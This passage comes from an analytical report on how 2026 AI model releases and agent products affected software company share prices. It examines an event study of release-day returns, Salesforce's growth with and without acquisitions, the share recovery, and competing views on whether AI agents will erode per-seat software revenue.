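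They then estimated each company's exposure from its share returns over 13 weeks:

R = α + β(AI) × AI + β(market) × M + error

R and M are the share's and the market's returns, as in an event study, but over a whole week and minus the return on a safe investment. If β(AI) is positive, the share tends to do better than expected from the market's return alone in weeks when AI use grows quickly, and if it is negative, the share tends to do worse. Thirteen weeks is a short period for estimating three numbers, so the estimate of any single company's exposure is very uncertain. Averaging over many companies reduces this uncertainty.

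Every week the researchers sorted all the companies by exposure into five groups of about 680. Around each release, they compared the most exposed group with the least exposed, giving larger companies more weight. From the release day to five trading days later, the most exposed group did better by an average of 1.7%.

That gap may have causes other than the release. For example, the most exposed shares had also risen more over the previous year, and shares that have risen recently often keep rising for a while, a pattern investors call momentum. The researchers therefore used several standard models to predict each group's return from its usual behaviour, and subtracted that prediction from the actual return.

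| What the adjustment allows for | Gap between the two groups | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.73% | 3.31 |
| The market's return | 1.23% | 2.12 |
| Also company size and cheapness | 0.73% | 1.37 |
| Also profitability and investment | 0.75% | 1.39 |
| Also momentum | 0.93% | 1.80 |

The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually want a value of about 2 to distinguish a result from chance. The t-statistic for the last result, 0.93%, is a little below that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.1% to 2%, so the true average gap could be zero or twice the estimate. The results in the two rows above it are weaker.

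Borri and colleagues also looked at 36 releases by other companies, such as Mistral and xAI. The gap was 0.98% before adjustment and 0.25% after the fullest adjustment, with a t-statistic of only 0.72. Releases by the five leading developers may therefore affect share prices more, although the difference between the two groups is uncertain.

Some of the 1.7% gap would probably have appeared without any release. In weeks without a major release by the five developers, the most exposed group still did better by 0.34%. The gap also began to open several days before releases. Investors may have expected some of the models, or the groups may have differed in some other way.

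### The entry for 5 February 2026

The study's calendar has one entry for 5 February 2026, with a note that mentions agent teams and a million-token context window, both features of Claude Opus 4.6. It has no entry for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the study, like share prices for the day, cannot be used to separate the effects of the two releases. The study also reports only averages over all 29 releases, not a separate result for 5 February.

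The six-day window is too long to isolate the effect of a release in such a busy month. For Claude Opus 4.6, it runs to 12 February, the day AppLovin lost almost a fifth of its value. AppLovin had the highest average exposure of any company in the S&P 500. If it was in the most exposed group that week, its fall made the group's result worse for a reason that may be unrelated to Claude Opus 4.6.

The next entry is a Google Gemini model released on 19 February. Its window runs to 26 February and includes the falls after Claude Code Security, IBM's fall and the rally of 24 February. The calendar lists only models, so these product announcements have no entries. The study therefore counts any effect they had as part of the reaction to Gemini.

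Measuring share prices over a very short window can miss a delayed reaction. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, but American investors reacted strongly only on 27 January, so a two-day window around the release would have ended too early.

### Why the study does not isolate software companies

Borri and colleagues sorted companies by exposure, meaning how their shares had moved with AI use, regardless of what the companies sold. Exposure therefore does not measure how much AI threatens a company. On average, retail was the most exposed industry and health the least. High technology's exposure was close to zero because the positive exposure of chip makers and other suppliers of AI equipment offset negative exposure elsewhere in the industry.

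Even that division has exceptions. AppLovin, a software company, was at the top of the S&P 500 ranking, while the chip maker AMD was near the bottom. Software companies could have been in any of the five groups, and a company could change groups from week to week.

The result is also a difference between the most and least exposed shares. A gap of 1.7% could mean that the most exposed rose by 1.7% while the least exposed did not change, or that the most exposed fell by 1% and the least exposed by 2.7%. The software fund could have risen or fallen in either case. The study is evidence that investors distinguish between companies when a major model comes out, but it does not estimate the releases' effect on Salesforce or ServiceNow.

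### Other studies of AI releases

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares R1 with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% after each release, and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.0% and 3.1%, but different companies lost value. After Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, fell 35.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, had no significant losses. An average for a whole market or sector can therefore hide most of what investors thought about a release.

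In *OpenAI's technological announcements*, Chou and colleagues studied Taiwanese shares that investors associate with AI. After OpenAI's announcements, these shares did better than shares in similar companies, and the gap grew over longer periods. Many of the gains from a new model may go to the companies associated with AI, but the study does not cover companies that sell business software.

A study of software companies alone would need to choose releases and products without regard to how shares had moved, and to use prices from the minutes around each announcement. It would also need to separate companies that Anthropic or OpenAI had named as partners from those that faced new competition. Otherwise, FactSet's rise on 24 February and its fall on 5 May would partly cancel out in the average, making it look as if investors had hardly reacted.

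## Software companies' results and customers' spending since February 2026

Company accounts published up to early December 2026 show no sign that large numbers of customers stopped paying for business software, though customers with three-year contracts may not have had a chance to leave yet. Salesforce, which commentators often named as a likely victim of coding agents, was growing almost as fast in the autumn as before the sell-off. Its shares were still down about 30% for the year. Share prices depend on what investors expect customers to do, so they can fall while customers are still paying.

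### Salesforce's growth with and without acquisitions

Salesforce's revenue in the quarter to July was $11.3 billion, 11% more than a year earlier. Salesforce (2026) attributed $456 million of that revenue to Informatica, a data-management company it bought in November 2025. Without Informatica, revenue grew by 6.4%, according to Bu's article *“SaaS末日”幸存者数量惊人* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

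Salesforce published its latest results, for the quarter to October, on 2 December. Revenue rose 13% to $11.63 billion, more than analysts expected, as Wheatley reported in *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (2026). Informatica contributed $470 million of that, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). Without Informatica, revenue would have grown about 8%.

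Even this figure includes some revenue from newer acquisitions. In August Salesforce expected two companies it was buying, Contentful and Fin, to add $200 million by the end of January. If half of that came in the quarter to October, the rest of the business grew by about 7.5%.

| Quarter to | Revenue | Growth | Growth without Informatica |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $10.3 billion | 9% | 9% |
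| July 2026 | $11.3 billion | 11% | 6.4% |
| October 2026 | $11.6 billion | 13% | about 8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $12.1–12.3 billion | 8–10% | slightly lower |

Salesforce's shares fell more than 10% in after-hours trading on 2 December because the forecast in the last row was below what analysts had hoped for. Most of the drop from 13% growth to between 8% and 10% is due to the timing of the Informatica acquisition. Informatica joined Salesforce in November 2025, so from the next quarter its revenue is in both years' figures and no longer adds much to growth.

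A slowdown appears in contracted revenue before it appears in revenue. Salesforce reports how much its existing contracts will bring in over the next 12 months, which it calls current remaining performance obligation. This was $33.6 billion at the end of October 2026, up 14%, according to Eastmoney's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026). The Informatica purchase inflates that growth too. Salesforce expects growth of 9% for the quarter to January, while analysts had forecast 11%. Salesforce (2025) reported growth of 11% at the end of October 2025, before the sell-off and the Informatica purchase. A fall from 11% to 9% suggests that the business is slowing mildly.

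Salesforce's net income fell 2.5% in the quarter to October, but its earnings per share rose 13%, entirely because a $25 billion buyback had reduced the number of shares. Dividing net income by earnings per share gives about 820 million shares, compared with about 955 million a year earlier.

### How much Agentforce contributes

Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, is the company's main answer to the fear that agents will make its software less valuable. By July, customers were paying for it at a rate of more than $1.5 billion a year, an increase of over 240%. But that quarter Salesforce had begun including Slackbot, the assistant in its messaging service Slack, and a product called Headless 360 in the figure, so some of the increase may be revenue it previously counted elsewhere.

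At $1.5 billion, Agentforce makes up about 3% of Salesforce's revenue but a larger share of its growth. If its pace rose by 240%, it was about $440 million a year earlier (1.5 / 3.4), so it added nearly $1.1 billion. Over the same period, Salesforce's revenue without Informatica grew by about $2.6 billion a year. By this estimate, Agentforce accounts for about 40% of that growth, and the rest of that revenue grew by about 4%.

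The estimate is rough because the wider definition exaggerates what Agentforce added, and some customers probably bought it with money they would otherwise have spent on other Salesforce products. Still, growth of 4% in the older products is closer to what worried investors in February than the headline 11%, though it is far from a collapse.

### Seats, contract lengths and prices

The number of paid seats would be the most direct test of the fear that agents let customers manage with fewer seats. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, told analysts in December that seats were "durable", according to Wheatley. His statement is weaker evidence than a seat count would be, and Salesforce's August announcement included neither that count nor a renewal rate.

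Benioff also said that Salesforce had extended the length of its contracts "across all segments and types". The contracted revenue does not obviously support this. Salesforce had $65.3 billion under contract at the end of October. Of this, $31.7 billion was due more than a year ahead, up 5% from $30.1 billion a year earlier, while revenue due within a year grew by 14%. Other things being equal, longer contracts should make the revenue due more than a year ahead grow faster than the rest. One possible explanation is that many older multi-year contracts are nearing their end, which reduces the amount due more than a year ahead until those customers renew.

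New orders are better evidence about Salesforce. Customers can stop buying extra seats at any time, so new orders should weaken before cancellations appear in revenue. Robin Washington, the company's finance and operations chief, said in August that growth in net new annual orders was the strongest in four years. Washington's statement does not separate orders for seats from orders for AI products.

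Salesforce still charges per seat, but it now sells more expensive editions of its sales and service software that include agents. Bookings for these editions more than doubled between the spring and summer quarters. If a customer moves to one of them, Salesforce can earn more from the same number of seats, or the same amount from fewer.

Salesforce has also agreed to buy companies that automate customer service. In June it agreed to pay $3.6 billion for Fin, presumably the business behind Intercom's agent of that name, which is priced per resolved question. In November it agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta Intelligence. The purchases suggest that Salesforce's own AI agents were not enough, and they give it a way to earn money from support work that doesn't require a software seat for an employee.

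In December Salesforce introduced ChatGPTforce, a plug-in that lets people use their Salesforce data inside OpenAI's ChatGPT. Salesforce already had similar links to Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. A salesperson can now update a sales record in ChatGPT without opening Salesforce. Desiree Motamedi, who runs product marketing at Salesforce, said the customer's existing permissions and controls still apply. That probably means each person still needs a Salesforce account, at least for now. But if salespeople rarely see Salesforce's own screens, the company may find it harder to defend its price at the next renewal.

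### S&P Global and other February casualties

S&P Global was the first large data company to give nervous investors a disappointing forecast. On 10 February it predicted adjusted earnings of $19.40 to $19.65 a share for 2026, while analysts had expected $19.94. The middle of the range was only 2% below that, but the shares closed 9.7% down, as Biswas and Kalita reported in *S&P Global shares fall on weak 2026 forecast, AI concerns* (2026). Moody's fell 6.8% the same day, and the insurance-data company Verisk fell nearly 5%. FactSet recovered from an early fall to close 0.8% up.

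The details of the forecast do not point to AI as the cause. S&P Global's revenue grew 9% in the last quarter of 2025 and its index business grew 14%, according to The Daily Upside's *S&P Global Shares Dragged by Market’s “Most Bearish Possible” AI Anxieties*. The company expected total growth to slow to between 6.6% and 8.6% in 2026. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets blamed the pressure on the shares partly on weaker growth in fees for rating new debt, a service no coding agent can replace. They were also disappointed by the revenue and margins of market intelligence, the division that sells financial data. Yet that was the only division whose growth had sped up, and it should have been the first to slow if customers had been replacing S&P Global's data with Claude.

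Thomson Reuters' results of 5 February, which were in line with estimates, are similarly poor evidence about the new models. Both companies were reporting on the last months of 2025, before Anthropic released its legal plug-in. Only their forecasts could reflect events in 2026, and forecasts made in early February could reflect very few of them.

ServiceNow's shares fell 10% in January even though its results were better than expected. By October, investors were treating its strong earnings as a reason to buy software shares again, according to *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade* (Sunil, 2026).

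### The recovery in software shares

Software shares fell further after early February. A State Street fund of software companies reached its low on 23 February, the day IBM fell 13%. The S&P 500 software and services index, which gives more weight to the largest companies, reached its low in April, more than 26% below its level in late January.

Ehsan (2026), in *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*, calculated that the iShares software fund rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October. The S&P 500 rose 13% in the same period. By Ehsan's figures, the fund's price on 13 April was about $78.70, slightly below the $79.53 it reached on the day of the two launches.

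Salesforce's results for the quarter to July greatly strengthened the recovery in software shares. On 27 August its shares rose 23%, their biggest daily gain in six years, and lifted much of the sector. Okta rose 29% that day and the security company CrowdStrike 20.5%. The results were modest. Growth without Informatica was 6.4%, and only $100 million of the increase in the forecast for the year came from Salesforce's existing business. Jackson Ader of KeyBanc, who had warned in February of Anthropic moving into new fields, said decent but unspectacular results caused such a strong reaction because people had realised the industry was more resilient than expected.

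The size of the jump is less surprising because small changes in expected long-term growth can move software shares a lot in either direction. With a 10% return and 5% growth, the textbook formula for share prices values a company at 20 times next year's payment. Raising expected growth to 5.9% increases that to 24.6 times, a 23% rise.

In early October the S&P 500 software and services index reached its highest level since November 2025, after its best quarter since the spring of 2020. The iShares fund closed at $111.31 on 12 October, about a third higher than on the evening before Anthropic and OpenAI released their models. It was up 5% since the start of the year but still slightly below its price a year earlier.

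Higher expected earnings account for only part of this recovery. Between the end of March and early October, analysts raised their forecast of the sector's earnings growth in 2026 from 13.8% to 20.6%, according to Sunil. That increases expected earnings by about 6% (1.206 / 1.138 = 1.060). If the software fund's expected earnings rose by the same amount, the remaining rise of about 33% came from investors paying more for each dollar of expected earnings. Ehsan also thought higher valuations were the main cause, and warned that one season of weak forecasts could reverse them.

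Software shares lost some of these gains in November. On 5 November Okta and Palantir fell about 10% and CrowdStrike 9%, while the year's weakest software shares barely moved, according to Moadel (2026), in *Palantir Tumbles 10%, CrowdStrike Sinks 9%*. Chip makers' shares fell much further after the Democrats won Congress in the American midterm elections and investors began to worry about political opposition to data centres. By 26 November the S&P 500's software index was slightly down for the year but ahead of the chip index. These figures come from Herbert (2026), in *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a Financial Times article in Arabic.

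Salesforce's share price recovery did not last. The shares were about 20% down for the year before the company's August results, so the 23% jump brought them almost back to their January level (0.80 × 1.23 = 0.98). Lange (2026) reported in *Salesforce's Revenue Grew 13%, but Its Stock Is Down 30% This Year* that they were about 30% down for the year on 4 December. They had lost nearly 30% since the day of the jump.

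### What separates the winners from the losers

Individual companies differ widely from the sector average. The table uses Herbert's figures for 26 November, except for Okta and monday.com, whose figures Bu gave in early September.

| Company | Main business | Share price since the start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Cybersecurity | +89% |
| Okta | Logins and identity checks | +86% (early September) |
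| CrowdStrike | Cybersecurity | +72% |
| Salesforce | Customer-management software | more than −30% |
| Adobe | Design and document software | more than −30% |
| monday.com | Software for organising tasks and projects | −35% (early September) |
| Intuit | Tax and accounting software | −58% |

The three winners are all security companies whose shares investors sold in February, when Anthropic introduced a tool for finding security flaws. Investors apparently misjudged at first whether AI would help or hurt these businesses.

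AI gives companies more reasons to buy security products. Attackers can use it, and an agent that works in a company's systems needs an identity and permissions, as an employee does. Okta's results give some support to this explanation. New products made up 30% of its bookings in its latest quarter, up from 5% the quarter before. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence took this as a sign that companies see identity security as an early priority when they deploy more agents.

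Bu's more general explanation is that companies do well if they solve difficult problems or own something that Anthropic and OpenAI could not copy at a reasonable cost. This fits monday.com, because a customer can use a coding agent to build a simple tool for organising tasks. It also fits Airtable, whose product is close to an enhanced spreadsheet. The Italian company Bending Spoons bought Airtable for $2.25 billion, although investors had valued it at $11.7 billion in 2021 and its revenue was still growing by about 20% a year.

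Most of the decline in Airtable's price was common to the software industry. *The SaaS debt trap* (Messer, 2026) reports that the median company's value fell from 18 times its annual revenue in 2021 to about 3 times. A company worth $11.7 billion would have dropped to just under $2 billion if its value had fallen at that rate and its revenue had not changed. Airtable did worse than average, since its revenue had grown.

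Bu's explanation doesn't fit Intuit or Salesforce well. Tax software has to follow complicated laws, and mistakes are costly, so it should be hard to replace for the same reasons people thought payroll software was safe. Salesforce holds years of its customers' data. Yet both companies did much worse than the sector. A better explanation may be that companies did well when AI made customers need more of their products. Companies that deploy agents have to buy more security, but they don't need more customer records or tax returns. The evidence is still thin, since it comes from a handful of companies and from share prices that changed direction twice in a year.

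None of these share price falls proves that a company is losing customers. Intuit's shares fell 58% because investors lowered their expectations for the company, and the same investors had been wrong about Okta in February.

### What buyers said about their software

In a survey of marketing teams by Frans Riemersma and the newsletter chiefmartec, 85.4% said they were using AI to enhance the functions of their existing software, 42.7% said they were using it for entirely new functions, and only 30.1% said they were using it to replace functions of rented software. Teams could give more than one answer, so many of those replacing something were also adding AI to other products.

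The survey appeared in December 2025, two months before the new models, so it can serve only as a baseline for their effect. Its question was also about functions rather than subscriptions, and a team may stop using one function of a product but still pay for the whole product. The result is close to the 35% in Retool's survey of its own customers, but that survey counted whole programs.

Later figures suggest that companies were adding AI to their software spending before cutting much of their existing software. *SaaS Buying Trends 2027* (Satish M, 2026) cites a Forrester finding that more than 80% of leaders expected their budgets to rise. It also cites Zylo, a subscription management company, which found that spending on applications built around AI had grown 108%. Zylo also found an average gap of 36% between companies' use of their licences and the level it recommends.

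A company that has paid for more software licences than its staff use can cut the unused ones without using AI. If software companies lose seats in 2027, some of the loss will come from such cuts, perhaps made to free up money for AI. A count of seats alone would not distinguish these cuts from losses caused by agents doing people's work.

Surveys like these record intentions and broad habits. To learn whether agents reduce spending on older software, researchers would need to ask the same companies before and after a renewal what they paid for each product, how many seats they had and why that number changed.

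### Where Anthropic's revenue came from

Anthropic's sales grew far faster than those of any established software company. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and $65 billion at the end of July. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Messer. Fortune reported in November, citing Anthropic's securities filing, that third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion. Salesforce's revenue was $11.6 billion in nearly the same three months.

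Software companies' results suggest that customers did not fund all their extra spending on Anthropic by cancelling other software. Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $15.6 billion higher than a year before. Gartner's estimate of $234 billion in exposed spending, about a fifth of the total, implies that companies spend about $1.2 trillion a year on business applications, or $290 billion a quarter. That total is probably a forecast for 2030, so current spending is lower, and losing $15.6 billion a quarter would reduce the sector's revenue by at least 5%. But Salesforce was still growing, and analysts were raising their forecasts for the sector's earnings.

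Most of the money must therefore have come from elsewhere. Some came from consumers, and some from software companies, which pay Anthropic to use Claude in their own products. This expense lowers their profits but not their sales. Companies may also have paid for Claude with money they would otherwise have spent on programmers, consultants or new staff.

Anthropic could still have taken growth from software companies. If a customer had planned to raise its spending on business applications from $10 million to $11 million, but kept it at $10 million and spent the other $1 million on Claude, the vendors would keep their existing revenue but together miss a 10% increase. Salesforce's accounts would show this as slower growth, which is roughly what they show for its older products. The accounts would look the same if customers were limiting their spending for some other reason.

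Better models have clearly hurt a few software companies. Messer gives the example of Jasper, a seller of AI writing tools, whose revenue fell from $120 million to $55 million in a year as the underlying models improved. Jasper is a poor guide to what will happen to Salesforce, because it added little that a general chatbot could not do and held none of its customers' essential records.

### Why contracts delay the evidence

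Business customers usually sign contracts for one or more years and pay for the agreed number of seats until the contract ends. A customer that decided in February 2026 to cut its seats by a fifth may have to wait until 2028 to do so. The vendor records the revenue evenly over the contract, so it reports no drop in revenue from that customer in the meantime.

Longer contracts delay the effect of spending cuts. If every customer cut its spending by the same percentage when its contract came up for renewal from 1 February, and renewal dates were spread evenly, 62.5% of customers with one-year contracts would have renewed by mid-September, the middle of the August-to-October quarter. Only 21% of those with three-year contracts would have done so.

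| Cut at each renewal | Revenue lost by that quarter, one-year contracts | Revenue lost by that quarter, three-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 4.2% |

If a vendor's customers were all on three-year contracts and each cut spending by a tenth when they renewed, the vendor would have lost only about 2% of its revenue by the autumn. A price rise or a small acquisition could easily hide such a loss. Excluding acquisitions, Salesforce's growth fell from 9% to about 7.5% in a year, a similar change. But businesses often slow by that much for ordinary reasons, so the figure supports neither side.

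The results make the worst predictions unlikely. If most customers had one-year contracts and had cut their spending by 20% when they renewed, Salesforce's revenue would have been more than a tenth lower than without those cuts. New AI products, which brought in 3% of revenue, probably could not have made up for that.

Companies that sell to small businesses should see any losses earlier, because small customers more often pay by the month or the year and have less data to move. The firms with 20 to 70 employees that dropped Salesforce in the first half of 2026 were customers of this kind. This may be one reason investors were especially worried about monday.com and Intuit, which both have many small customers.

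If Benioff is right that Salesforce's contracts are getting longer, customers may be confident in the product, or Salesforce may be offering them better terms to commit before they have looked at alternatives. In either case, longer contracts would further delay evidence of whether customers still want as many seats.

### Whether the panic was mistaken or early

*The SaaSpocalypse that wasn't* (Henriques, Sonnenfeld and Tian, 2026) called the selling a "misguided panic". The article was published a few hours after Salesforce's August results and used Salesforce, IBM and the travel company Booking as examples of businesses that would gain from AI. It mainly argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable, while a company's data about its customers is not. An AI agent trying to close a sale has to look up the customer, record what was said and store the contract, and large companies already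 keep these records in Salesforce.

They also pointed to Agentforce, which had gone from a yearly pace of $100 million to $1.5 billion within 18 months of its launch. Customers were willing to buy agents from Salesforce, but the figure depends partly on the wider definition, and Agentforce is still small compared with the seats it might replace. Control of the data does not determine the price either, because customers can keep their records in Salesforce and still pay for fewer seats.

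Chris Selland takes the opposite view in *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It’s Not Wrong* (2026). Selland, who describes himself as an enthusiastic Anthropic customer, thinks investors were right about the direction but wrong about the timing and the first target. He argues that a vendor's business model fails years before customers remove its software, and that the 2026 rebound reflects this delay.

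Selland divides the industry into two markets. One is personal productivity software, such as word processors, spreadsheets and design tools. A company may buy thousands of seats, but each person works alone and can switch fairly easily. The other is enterprise software, such as Salesforce and Workday, which manages work that passes between many people and departments. Selland expects Anthropic to take users from Microsoft, Adobe and Zoom first, and enterprise systems to lose workflows later, one at a time.

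Share prices in 2026 do not follow this division closely. Adobe has fallen sharply, as Selland's argument would suggest, but Microsoft recovered during the year, and Salesforce fell about as much as Adobe. Selland reasonably advises against reading much into daily prices, but that leaves little evidence for his claim so far. Because he expects several years of good results before the decline, the claim is also difficult to disprove in the meantime.

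Messer makes a more pessimistic version of the argument, accusing Salesforce and several competitors of borrowing record amounts to buy back their own shares after prices fell, and of presenting this as an AI strategy. Debt would make a slow loss of customers more dangerous, because interest payments stay the same when revenue shrinks. Salesforce's accounts support part of this. The buyback was large, and it explains why earnings per share rose while net income fell. But the accounts do not show that the company is having trouble paying its debts.

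Most professional investors and analysts now take a view between these positions. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir said the SaaSpocalypse "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. Lawrence Jamieson of Barclays told Herbert that investors used to see the whole sector as threatened and now try to pick out the lasting winners. Kristina Hooper, a strategist at Man Group, doubted that investors could identify them yet.

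Good results in 2026 fit both readings, so the renewals of 2027 and 2028 will be more informative. Ehsan recommends watching net revenue retention, seat counts and the move to usage pricing. If seats fall while net revenue retention stays above 100%, vendors are managing to charge for agents' work. If both fall, Selland is probably right. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to established software companies.
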